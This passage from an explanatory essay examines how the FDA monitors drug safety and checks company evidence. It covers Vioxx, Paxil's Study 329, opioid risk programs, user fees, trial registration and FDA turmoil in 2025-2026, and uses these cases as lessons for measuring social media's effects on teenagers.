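If one drug caused sudden liver failure and another caused heart attacks, each might make 1,000 extra people ill for every million who took it. Among 3,000 patients, three cases of liver failure would alarm any doctor, but 33 heart attacks instead of 30 would go unnoticed, since luck alone often produces a bigger difference. The FDA's guidance therefore says that researchers can interpret a very rare event without a comparison group, but need one to detect a rise in a common event.

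### Six million reports a year

The FDA (2026) reported receiving about 6 million adverse-event reports a year across all its products. It kept them in seven databases until March 2026, when it began merging the databases into one that publishes reports as they arrive. Companies' reporting duties stayed the same, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

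The FDA (2024) tells its reviewers to screen new reports on a drug every week for its first three years. They also run statistical searches for unusual patterns. If liver failure appeared in 1% of all reports in the database but in 6% of the reports on one drug, reviewers would read that drug's liver failure reports in full, checking when each patient started the drug and what else might explain the illness. The agency treats the statistical result only as a reason to look further, because liver failure can be common in a drug's reports for other reasons, such as doctors giving the drug to people whose livers are already failing.

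This system works best for rare and striking harms. Doctors' case reports first revealed that several drugs, including thalidomide, cause birth defects.

Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. The figure was 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is hard to miss because the patient's skin comes away in sheets, yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national program.

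The FDA also cannot calculate a reliable rate of harm from these reports. It can use prescription data to estimate how many people take a drug, but it does not know what share of cases doctors report. Suppose it has 200 reports of kidney failure for one drug and 100 for another. If two million people took the first drug and doctors reported 5% of cases, there were 4,000 cases, or 1 in 500 patients. If 100,000 people took the second and doctors reported 20%, perhaps because of a newspaper story, there were 500 cases, or 1 in 200. The rate of kidney failure would be two and a half times as high for the second drug, even though it had half as many reports.

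When a drug causes a common illness, doctors often don't suspect the drug, so they don't report it. For example, few people blame arthritis pills when a 65-year-old who takes them has a heart attack.

### Vioxx

Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve arthritis pain without causing the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials by then, and the FDA saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes among them.

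Merck then ran a larger trial, called VIGOR, to test the benefit to the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen. The Vioxx group had fewer ulcers and bleeds but 20 heart attacks, compared with four in the naproxen group. Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* article reporting the trial that November left out three of the 20 heart attacks. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about the missing three more than four months before publication. The article also described the difference in heart attacks between the two drugs as a benefit of naproxen, not a harm of Vioxx.

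Merck also argued that naproxen protects the heart as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug had changed the risk. But to explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS that there had been "very little evidence" for the idea. Merck did have one good piece of evidence, a placebo-controlled study of Alzheimer's patients that had found no extra heart trouble after 14 months.

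In February 2001 the FDA put the question to an advisory committee. By Woodcock's account, nobody could say what had caused the difference, and the plan was to describe it on the label. In a separate analysis that year, Mukherjee (2001) reported that people taking Vioxx in VIGOR had 2.4 times the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events combined. In September the FDA wrote to Merck that its promotion of Vioxx "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings", according to CBS News. But the agency had to negotiate the label's wording because it could not order a company to change a label. The new label appeared in April 2002, 22 months after Merck had submitted the trial, by the Senate Finance Committee's count.

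Better evidence already existed during those months, spread across many trials. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (*Lancet*, 2004) combines the randomized trials cumulatively, in the order they were done. By the end of 2000 they included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and people on Vioxx had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of the comparison groups. It made little difference whether the comparison group took a placebo, naproxen or another painkiller, which is hard to reconcile with Merck's explanation. The paper concludes that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier. That may be too confident, because with so few heart attacks the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3. But there was ample reason to run a trial designed to settle the question, and the FDA had no power to order one.

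Vioxx's heart risk became clear in a trial that Merck was running for a different purpose, to test whether the drug could prevent colon polyps in 2,600 people without heart disease. Of those on Vioxx, 3.5% had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on placebo, or about one extra person for every 60 patients. Topol (2004) complained in *Failing the Public Health* that the risk had come to light "only by happenstance". Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. By then Americans had filled about 105 million prescriptions for it. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from 47,000 people, according to The New York Sun's *Key Events in the Saga of Vioxx*.

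David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that November that as many as 139,000 Americans might have suffered serious harm from Vioxx, and that 30 to 40% of them had probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that this suggested between 26,000 and 55,600 deaths, though Graham's superior at the agency disputed the figures at the hearing. Graham had applied the extra risk seen in trials to the number of people who took the drug, so an error in either number would change the total. The share who died is also uncertain. In Graham's own study of patient records, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), 27% of the heart cases were fatal, which would reduce the highest estimate to about 38,000. Nobody can count the deaths directly, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other.

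That study showed that ordinary medical records could reveal what reports had missed. Graham and colleagues used records from Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, to find 8,143 people on painkillers like these who had had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. They compared each one with four similar patients who had not. The odds of a heart attack were 59% higher on Vioxx than on a rival drug, celecoxib, and more than three times as high on the larger doses. Naproxen did not protect against heart attacks.

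### What Congress added in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA most of the powers it had lacked over Vioxx and set new rules on publishing trial results. The agency can now order changes to a drug's safety warnings. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it objects, and after a short negotiation the FDA can impose its own version.

The FDA can also order a company to study a possible serious risk after approval, but only if it concludes that adverse-event reports and medical records will not answer the question. It can demand a randomized trial only if a cheaper kind of study would not be enough.

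Congress also told the FDA to build a system that could search the records of 100 million patients. The system, called Sentinel, leaves the records with the insurers and health systems that own them. The FDA sends them all the same program to run on their own data, and they return totals, such as how many people took a drug and how many of them then had a heart attack. The FDA can use these totals to calculate how often a problem occurs, which it cannot do with adverse-event reports alone because they do not show how many people took the drug.

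The blood thinner dabigatran, approved in 2010, was an early test of the system. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking it, far more than for warfarin, the old drug it replaced. A search of the records suggested that new users of dabigatran bled less often than new users of warfarin. Doctors had probably been more likely to report bleeding on dabigatran because it was new, while warfarin was already well known to cause bleeding. A later FDA study of 134,000 Medicare patients, which adjusted more carefully for differences between the two groups, found more bleeding from the gut on dabigatran but less in the brain and fewer deaths.

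Records of millions of people reduce the role of chance, but the people who take one drug may still differ from those who take another. Naproxen shows how much this matters for small effects. In the Kaiser records, the odds of a heart attack were 14% higher for people on naproxen than for people who had stopped taking such painkillers. But *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, which combined earlier studies of the same general kind, put the risk 14% lower. Records could reveal the danger of Vioxx because its effect was large. To establish an effect of 10 or 15% on a common illness, researchers usually need to assign patients to drugs at random.

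The law also required the FDA to summarize the reports on each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. Congress dropped this requirement in 2016, after the agency concluded that the summaries mostly repeated what its routine screening had already found. A law requiring platforms to file reports on a fixed schedule could similarly waste reviewers' time.

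The FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or risk program, for a drug too dangerous to sell with only a label. Thalidomide, which treats a complication of leprosy and a cancer of the bone marrow, is sold in the United States under one of the strictest programs. Doctors and pharmacies must register, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests before getting more pills. Other programs only require companies to hand out leaflets or offer training. Companies usually have to assess after 18 months, three years and seven years whether a program is working.

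### How many required studies get finished

Companies are slow to finish the studies they are supposed to run after a drug is approved. A 2017 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* traced 614 studies that companies had to run, or had promised to run, on drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years after approval, just over half were complete and about a fifth had not started. Some of the finished studies had missed their deadlines, so the share completed on time must have been lower. Herder and Cortez write in *A “DESI” for Devices?* that studies after approval seldom improve on the evidence already gathered, and that the FDA rarely threatens a fine when they run late.

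The fines would also not deter a large company. The 2007 law capped them at $10 million per proceeding, before later adjustments for inflation. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, so the largest possible fine would have equaled about a day and a half of sales. The FDA can also declare a drug misbranded if its maker does not carry out a required study, but taking a useful drug from patients is a harsh penalty for a late report, and companies know the agency is reluctant to impose it.

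### Labels and risk programs for opioids

The FDA used nearly all of these tools on opioid painkillers, and they did little to stop the epidemic. It put its strongest warning on OxyContin in 2001, but the number of opioid prescriptions filled in the US kept rising for about another decade. Overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose roughly fivefold between 1999 and 2017, although some of the later victims had also taken illegal fentanyl.

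In 2012 the agency approved a risk program for long-acting opioids such as OxyContin. The manufacturers had to pay for courses on safe prescribing, but doctors did not have to take them. After five years only a little over a quarter of the 320,000 prescribers in the target group had completed one, and neither the companies nor the FDA could tell whether the courses had changed how doctors prescribed.

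A stricter program covered fast-acting fentanyl products, which the FDA had approved for cancer patients already used to strong opioids. A first dose can kill someone who is not. Doctors had to enroll and sign a form saying they understood this. Even so, researchers who later checked insurance records found that between a third and a half of the patients who received these products were not used to opioids.

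Monitoring of prescription drug abuse was also weak. According to the FDA, people who abuse a prescription drug often got it from someone else, so no doctor connects their overdose with a prescription. Much of the harm happens outside clinics and hospitals, and often only the user knows which drug was involved and how it was taken. The agency therefore also looks at calls to poison centers, national surveys and death records.

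A company can also reduce abuse of its product without reducing deaths. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a tablet that was harder to crush. Abuse of OxyContin fell, which would have made the change look like a success in Purdue's own figures. But many users switched to heroin, and economists who compared states found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin abuse had been most common.

In 2013, eighteen years after approving OxyContin, the FDA ordered opioid manufacturers to study how often patients who took the drugs for months or years became addicted or overdosed. It used the results to strengthen the drugs' labels in July 2025.

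### Teenage depression and user complaints

If social media makes some teenagers depressed, its effect would be like that of the invented drug that causes depression. In recent government surveys, roughly 15 to 20% of American teenagers have a major depressive episode each year. If a new feature raised the rate from 15% to 15.5%, 50,000 more teenagers out of ten million would have depression. A doctor who sees 100 teenagers a year would still have 15 or 16 depressed patients.

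The FDA warns in its guidance on drug trials that routine monitoring can underestimate or entirely miss effects on mood, and it recommends specific questionnaires. Similarly, a social media platform's dashboard shows whether teenagers come back to the app, but not whether they are depressed. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in depression from 15% to 15.5% of teenagers, researchers would need about 110,000 teenagers with a feature and as many without it. Almost no drug trial is that large, but a large platform could easily withhold a feature from that many teenagers for a year and survey both groups about their mood.

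A count of the complaints that platforms already collect from users would have many of the same faults as adverse-event reports. If complaints about bullying doubled, the cause might be more bullying, a news story, or a complaint button that had become easier to find. Each platform would also be collecting the complaints about its own product. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA's monitoring gets much of its strength from doctors, insurers and others who are independent of the drug companies, and that artificial intelligence has few equivalents. Social media also lacks them, since no professional is obliged to act in a user's interest when a feed does harm.

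Complaints could still reveal a new and distinctive harm, such as a scam in which strangers pose as classmates to get intimate pictures. A hundred similar complaints in a week would justify an investigation, even without calculating rates. Platforms also have an advantage over the FDA because they know exactly how many people used a feature and can assign it at random. Suppose 500,000 randomly chosen teenagers get a new messaging feature and another 500,000 don't, and the first group sends 400 complaints about strangers while the second sends 300. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 50, so the feature almost certainly increased complaints, provided that both groups could complain equally easily.

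The same comparison would fail to detect a difference in depression rates between 15% and 15.5%. At those rates, the group without the feature would contain 75,000 depressed teenagers and the group with it 77,500. If one in 1,000 of these teenagers complained to the platform, the company would receive about 75 complaints from the first group and 78 from the second.

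## Who checks the company's evidence

A drug company designs and pays for the trials used to decide whether it can sell its drug. Its own statisticians, or contractors it hires, do the first analysis, and the company owns the data. Merck's explanation of the Vioxx heart attacks showed how a company can interpret an unfavorable result in its own favor. The reliability of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the outsiders who check it, who chooses and pays them, and what they can stop.

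| Who checks | What they examine | Who chooses them | Who pays them | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviewers | The trial plan, then all the data | The FDA | Taxpayers and company fees | A trial, or the sale of the drug |
| Ethics boards | The trial plan and consent forms | The hospital or university, or the company if it hires a commercial board | The hospital, university or company | A trial at the sites they oversee |
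| Trial safety boards | Results so far, while the trial is running | Usually the company | The company | Nothing directly, since they advise the company |
| Advisory committees | The analyses by the company and the FDA | The FDA | The FDA | Nothing, since their votes are advice |
| Accredited private reviewers | Applications for lower-risk devices | The company, from an FDA list | The company | Nothing, since the FDA decides |

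### What each check has caught and missed

Companies send the FDA data on each trial patient, while regulators in most other countries have traditionally worked from the company's own analyses. According to Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, a typical FDA review of a new drug involves hundreds of thousands of pages, and reviewers may rerun the company's calculations or go through individual patients' records.

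In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA physician, checked GlaxoSmithKline's evidence on the diabetes drug Avandia. The company had run a trial to find out whether the drug harmed the heart, and reported that it did not raise the overall rate of heart trouble. Marciniak read a sample of 549 patients' records and found about a dozen people on Avandia whose serious heart problems were missing from the company's count. The FDA restricted the drug and made the company pay for an outside recount. Researchers at Duke University did the recount and got much the same result as the company had, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. Marciniak's alarm may have been false, but both his review and the recount required the patients' records.

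Ethics boards do most of their work before anyone enrolls in a trial. A board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It judges whether the risks are reasonable and whether volunteers will understand them. Commercial boards charge a fee for each study, and a company that dislikes one board can go to another. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three commercial boards by sending them a made-up company's proposal to test a gel that did not exist, which surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens. Two boards rejected the proposal, and the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously.

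University boards face the opposite complaint. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, told the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, that each academic medical center has become its "own mini FDA", so a company waits for one review after another (*Congressional Proposal Would Expand US FDA Role In Clinical Trials*, 2026).

When the patients and doctors in a trial don't know who is getting the drug, someone else has to watch whether one group is dying faster. This is the job of a safety board, usually a few outside physicians and a statistician, who look at the results by group every few months and advise the company to continue, change or stop the trial. The trial of heart-rhythm drugs described earlier ended early on such a board's advice, which probably saved lives. The US government sponsored that trial, but Merck appointed the board for its own trial of Vioxx. In November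 1999, according to a 2007 article in the *BMJ* by Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, the board learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. It let the trial go on and asked Merck for a further analysis of the heart cases. The chairman and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock. The decision may have been defensible, since the trial was nearly over and the cause of the difference was uncertain, but it would be easier to defend if the chairman had owned no stock. The FDA requires a safety board only in special cases, such as emergency research on patients who cannot consent.

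The FDA decides whether to consult an advisory committee. It picks the members, mostly academic physicians, and screens them for financial ties to the company, though it can waive a conflict. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then decided. The FDA went against the vote 22% of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Its approval of Aduhelm against a committee's advice was therefore unusual. A bigger worry is that the FDA now seldom consults a committee. It did so for 55% of new drugs in 2010 and 6% in 2021. Since 2007 the law has required the FDA to explain any decision not to consult a committee on a drug with a new active ingredient, but a short explanation is enough.

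### Reviewers whom the company hires

Private reviewers of medical devices come closest to what people usually mean by third-party review, because they are neither the company nor the regulator. Congress created the private review program in 1997. A company with a low- or moderate-risk device can submit its application to an accredited organization, which applies the FDA's criteria and recommends whether the agency should clear the device. According to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program*, about half of the applications in the equivalence program are eligible, and the company pays the reviewer directly, with no FDA fee.

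The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers applications from October 2022 to March 2026. The agency had finished with 233 of them, all of which the private reviewers had recommended for clearance. The FDA cleared 203 of the devices and found nine not equivalent. The other 21 applications ended without a ruling, mostly because the company withdrew.

The private reviewers' perfect record of favorable recommendations looks bad, but it partly reflects their practice of sending questions to the company first and passing the application on only once they are satisfied. The weakest devices may therefore never get as far as a recommendation. Reviewers also spent two to three months on an average application, which suggests they did some work. Still, the FDA had to ask for more information 64 times, and if it had accepted every recommendation, about one in 24 of the devices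 it ruled on would have gone on sale against its judgment. The agency says it is changing the program to avoid routinely repeating the private reviewers' work, which would save time but remove the only check that has caught their mistakes.

Few companies use the program. The reviewers send in about 70 applications a year, while the FDA receives more than 3,000 directly. Two of the nine accredited organizations handled 244 of the 255 applications the FDA accepted in the period. An auditor who keeps finding fault may not be hired again, so any law that relies on paid auditors of platforms, as some proposals do, will have to deal with the same incentive.

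### The 1992 bargain over fees

FDA reviewers also depend on company money, though in a different way. In the early 1990s the agency had too few reviewers, and patients and companies waited years for decisions. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge companies for reviews and spend the money on staff. In return the FDA committed to deadlines, aiming to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of ordinary ones within twelve months, a target it later cut to ten.

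The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Companies also pay an annual fee for each approved product. The application fee is the same whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

By the GAO's count, the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The fees don't explain all of that drop, because the agency had already begun to speed up AIDS and cancer drugs. But review was understaffed, and hiring several hundred people is a good explanation for most of it.

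Companies had good reason to accept the bargain. A drug that sells $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day, so today's fee equals less than two days of sales. If the fee brings approval forward by a year, the company earns back far more than it paid.

Fees from regulated industries now supply a little under half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. Congress has to renew the law authorizing the drug fees every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with drug companies over how the agency will use the money and how fast it will work. The agency consults patient groups, but they don't take part in those negotiations. If a renewal failed, the FDA would have to dismiss a large part of its staff, which gives officials a strong reason to reach an agreement.

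The early terms are the best evidence that this arrangement favored companies. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. The law also required the agency to keep up its own spending on reviews or lose the fees, so when money was tight, it cut other work. Vioxx came on the market during those years. Congress loosened the restriction on using fees for monitoring in 2002 and dropped it in 2007.

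It is harder to show that fees change decisions about particular drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA economists disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some errors but stood by the conclusion. In 2014 Cassie Frank and colleagues found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the 1992 law were withdrawn or got a new warning of the strongest kind within 16 years, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Part of that rise could come from the FDA becoming more willing to add warnings. Withdrawals alone barely changed, from 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began to 3.47% in the eight years after, according to the GAO.

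When the health department's inspector general surveyed FDA drug reviewers in 2002, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations. In a 2016 study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the industry. The study doesn't show whether those 15 had been harsh or lenient as reviewers. A reviewer who hopes for a job at a drug company may want a reputation for rigor or for being helpful.

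On this evidence, the fees probably sped up reviews and gave companies a say in what the agency works on, but little evidence shows that they buy approvals. Congress sets the terms, and a company that pays the fee can't choose its reviewer or go elsewhere, unlike a device maker that uses a private reviewer.

### Paxil and the trials that doctors never saw

Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved, and they rely on medical journals for evidence about those uses. Until fairly recently, companies could choose which trials to submit to the journals.

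In the 1990s, the company that became GlaxoSmithKline tested its antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) in Study 329, which randomly assigned 275 depressed teenagers to Paxil, an older antidepressant or a placebo for eight weeks. Paxil did not beat placebo on either of the two main endpoints or any of the six secondary endpoints in the trial's plan. According to a 1998 internal document, it would be "commercially unacceptable" to publish a statement that the drug had not been shown to work. The 2001 article on the trial called Paxil generally well tolerated and effective in adolescents, basing the claim of effectiveness on a few other measures chosen later. It also played down the harms. Eleven teenagers on Paxil had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo, and several of the eleven had become suicidal or harmed themselves.

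FDA staff judged that Study 329 had failed, and the agency never approved Paxil for children. But the FDA treated what companies sent it as confidential, and in 2002 American doctors wrote more than two million Paxil prescriptions for children and teenagers. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for hiding its results. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post its trials online. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to federal charges, including promoting Paxil for patients under 18, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs.

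Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, showed that Paxil was not an isolated case. Companies have to tell the FDA about a trial before it starts if they hope to use it for approval, and the agency releases its reviews of the drugs it approves. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Turner and colleagues used those reviews to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each trial.

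| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published with that result | Published as if the drug had worked | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug worked | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| It failed, or the result was questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them favorable, and concluded that antidepressants succeed in 94% of trials. In the FDA's files, the figure was 51%. Each of the 12 drugs did beat placebo when Turner's team combined all the trials of that drug, but the published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did.

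The case shows that third-party review and publication serve different purposes. FDA staff had examined all 74 trials and correctly sorted the good results from the bad. This didn't help doctors choosing between a drug and talking therapy, because they were reading the journals. A platform regulator that examined companies' experiments in private would leave parents and schools in the same position.

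### Registering a trial before it starts

Congress set up a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law, and from 2005 the leading medical journals refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance. A 2007 FDA law required registration for most drug and device trials after Phase 1. The organization running the trial must register it and name the main endpoint within 21 days of enrolling the first volunteer. It must post results, including a table of adverse events, within a year of collecting the last data on that endpoint, but can delay posting if the product isn't approved yet. A rule that took effect in 2017 extended the duty to post results to products that never reach the market, whose failures had previously stayed private.

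Registration makes the tactic used with Study 329 much easier to spot, because anyone can compare the registered endpoint with the published one.

Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new rule by September 2019. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, which often have no staff assigned to reporting results. The FDA can seek fines of $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation, but it did not send its first formal notice of a violation until April 2021. In the next few years it sent only a handful more and fined nobody.

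Even so, the public record has improved. In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four newer antidepressants. Half of the 30 trials had not shown that the drug worked. Journals had published seven of those 15 accurately, compared with three of 36 in the earlier group. Six were still unpublished, and two had been published as if they showed that the drug worked. The improvement can't be credited to the law alone, since the journals' own rule and the embarrassment caused by the 2008 article came at about the same time.

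Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024), in *Researcher Access to Social Media Data*, quote a 2015 letter in which the drug industry's main lobby group warned that mandatory data sharing would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. They find that no real harm to privacy or to incentives has followed. This is hard to prove, because nobody can count the drugs that companies decided not to develop, but the industry has not produced a good example of harm either. Summary results go on a public website, while individual patients' records, which could identify them, go only to approved researchers under strict conditions. Morten and colleagues want the same division for researchers' access to platform data. They also stress that sharing schemes funded by the drug industry produced little useful research, and that a disclosure law does little without an independent body to run it. The compliance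 figures support the second point.

### Kapczynski's case for the FDA

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, thinks two common arguments for having a government agency do this work are inadequate. The first is that the FDA protects people from dangerous medicines. Libertarians and some very sick patients reply that the risk is theirs to take. The second is that sellers know more than buyers, so somebody has to certify quality. The law professor Richard Epstein replies that private bodies could do that. He would have the FDA compete with them and give up its power to ban drugs.

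Kapczynski, building on work by Rebecca Eisenberg, argues that the FDA's main function is to get evidence produced and then check it. Both answers above assume that the evidence already exists. A trial costs millions of dollars, and anybody can use the result once it is known. A patent gives a company a reason to pay for favorable evidence about its drug, because only that company can sell it, but the company has an equally strong reason to avoid unfavorable evidence.

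Rival companies have too little reason to test each other's products for harm. Suppose a $100 million trial would show that a popular drug causes heart attacks, and that its customers would then divide evenly among five competitors, earning each of them $60 million. Together the five would gain $300 million, but any one of them that paid for the trial alone would lose $40 million, so none of them runs it. Kapczynski's real example is Vioxx. Merck's own scientists had raised the possibility of heart trouble early on, but none of the studies the company ran to win approval was designed to look for it.

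Kapczynski also distinguishes certifying from what she calls validating. Validating a drug trial requires all the data, a team of specialists and the power to demand answers, whereas someone certifying a hotel can judge it by staying a night. She doubts that a market would supply validation unless the law turned private reviewers into small regulators. The record of the private device reviewers is consistent with her view, though they handle simple products and the evidence is limited.

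One could accept all of this and still reject premarket approval. If the aim is information, the government could order the trials, publish the results and let doctors and patients decide. This would apply required measurement with outside review to drugs. Kapczynski would reply that companies do the studies because they can't sell without them, and that they rarely finish on time the studies due after approval. Before Congress lowers the standard for approval, she wants to know why those studies are late and wants the FDA to have the means to change that. Her argument is strong for drugs but weaker for products whose makers run the experiments anyway, where the difficulty is getting the results.

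Her argument also has a gap. It explains why somebody other than the company must check the evidence, but it does not guarantee that the agency will be left alone to do so. She partly concedes this when she notes that the FDA has not always managed to police companies.

### The agency in 2025 and 2026

Critics worried for years that the FDA was too close to companies. Since 2025 they have worried at least as much about the White House and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

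In April 2025 the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare drug reviewers, but it cut many of the staff who wrote policy, ran meetings and handled records for them. The FDA's drug center approved 46 novel drugs that year, only four fewer than in 2024, but that total is little evidence of how carefully the remaining staff could check each one.

Leadership changed faster than at any time in the agency's recent history. When Tracy Beth Høeg took over the drug center in December 2025, she was its fifth leader that year, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA appoints another new CDER director, selecting Dr Tracy Beth Høeg*. One of her predecessors had resigned after the government put him on leave over his personal conduct. The next, the veteran cancer regulator Richard Pazdur, announced his retirement within weeks of taking the job. Høeg held the job until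 May 2026. In September the FDA gave permanent posts to Michael Davis at the drug center and Karim Mikhail, who used to run a drug company, at the biologics center (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*).

The FDA has had no permanent commissioner since Marty Makary resigned on 12 May 2026. After withdrawing its nominee to replace him, the White House named Sara Brenner, an adviser to Kennedy, as acting commissioner on 30 November, and her predecessor's resignation took effect on 4 December. According to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), the agency may have a series of temporary leaders until 2029, because acting heads can usually serve about seven months and Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

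Some of the complaints are about officials overriding reviewers. In April 2025 Brenner told vaccine staff to delay a decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which they were widely expected to approve. The FDA approved it the next month with new restrictions. Al-Faruque also reports that Prasad, when he ran the biologics center, overruled his reviewers to deny or delay approval of Moderna's flu vaccine and a treatment for Huntington's disease. Senior officials have always had this power, and in 2016 Janet Woodcock used it to approve a muscular dystrophy drug that her reviewers thought unproven. An override threatens the agency's independence when the reasons are political, and outsiders can judge whether they are only if they can read what the reviewers wrote.

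The priority vouchers raised the same question more systematically. Makary announced the program in June 2025 for drugs that served "national priorities", one of which was affordability, and promised reviews in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. A council of senior officials discussed each application, though the relevant center kept the final decision and the legal standard stayed the same. Critics said the government was rewarding companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands on drug prices. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the program "the worst of both worlds" because it invited political influence and many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes anyway (Kuntz 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*). Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost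 "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Even industry groups asked the agency to be more open about the program.

Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved its national priority voucher program, but the health department says it is still going. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern 2026), 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 had won approval, some of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The FDA has issued no new vouchers since Makary left, the council has stopped meeting, and career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting. The program shows that a commissioner could create a faster review process without a new law and decide which companies could use it, though none of this shows that the agency approved a bad drug.

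The FDA also seems to have stepped back from one of its more useful recent reforms. In 2025 it began publishing its letters rejecting drugs. Companies had been free to describe those letters as they liked. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among patients on the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that publication appeared to have paused.

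Some members of Congress want to hand part of the FDA's checking to third parties. A bipartisan draft bill that Rep. Jake Auchincloss released in May 2026 would have the agency test third-party oversight of lower-risk Phase 1 trials. It is modeled on Australia's system, where an ethics committee reviews the trial and the company then notifies the regulator, which doesn't examine it in advance. The American version would be tighter. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss (2026), the FDA would decide which trials are eligible, and qualified third parties would oversee them within its rules. Auchincloss hopes to attach the bill to the renewal of the user-fee law in 2027.

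The case for third-party review of early trials is that the trials are small and that companies are moving them to countries that let them start sooner. But a Phase 1 trial is often the first time anyone has taken the drug, which is why the FDA now gets 30 days to block a trial before it starts. If companies could choose and pay the third parties, they could look for a lenient one, as they can with commercial ethics boards. The FDA could prevent this by assigning the reviewers and collecting the fees itself, as it does for new drugs.

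## Measuring what social media does to its users

Complaints reveal little about a common illness such as depression, so measuring a platform's effects on its users requires other methods. Companies estimate how much of what people see breaks the platform's rules, ask users about their experiences on the platform, and run experiments. Outside researchers can't alter a feed, so they run their own surveys of teenagers or pay people to leave a platform.

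### Rule-breaking posts and bullied teenagers

The safety figures that platforms publish are mostly prevalence metrics. A company draws a random sample of the content people viewed, trained raters judge whether each item broke the company's rules, and the company reports the share that did. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a plan for courts that find a platform liable, compares one such figure with a survey result. Facebook reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.08% of views, while 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds surveyed said that someone had bullied them in the past seven days. The comparison is loose, because the 11% seems to come from Instagram, which has the same owner but different users.

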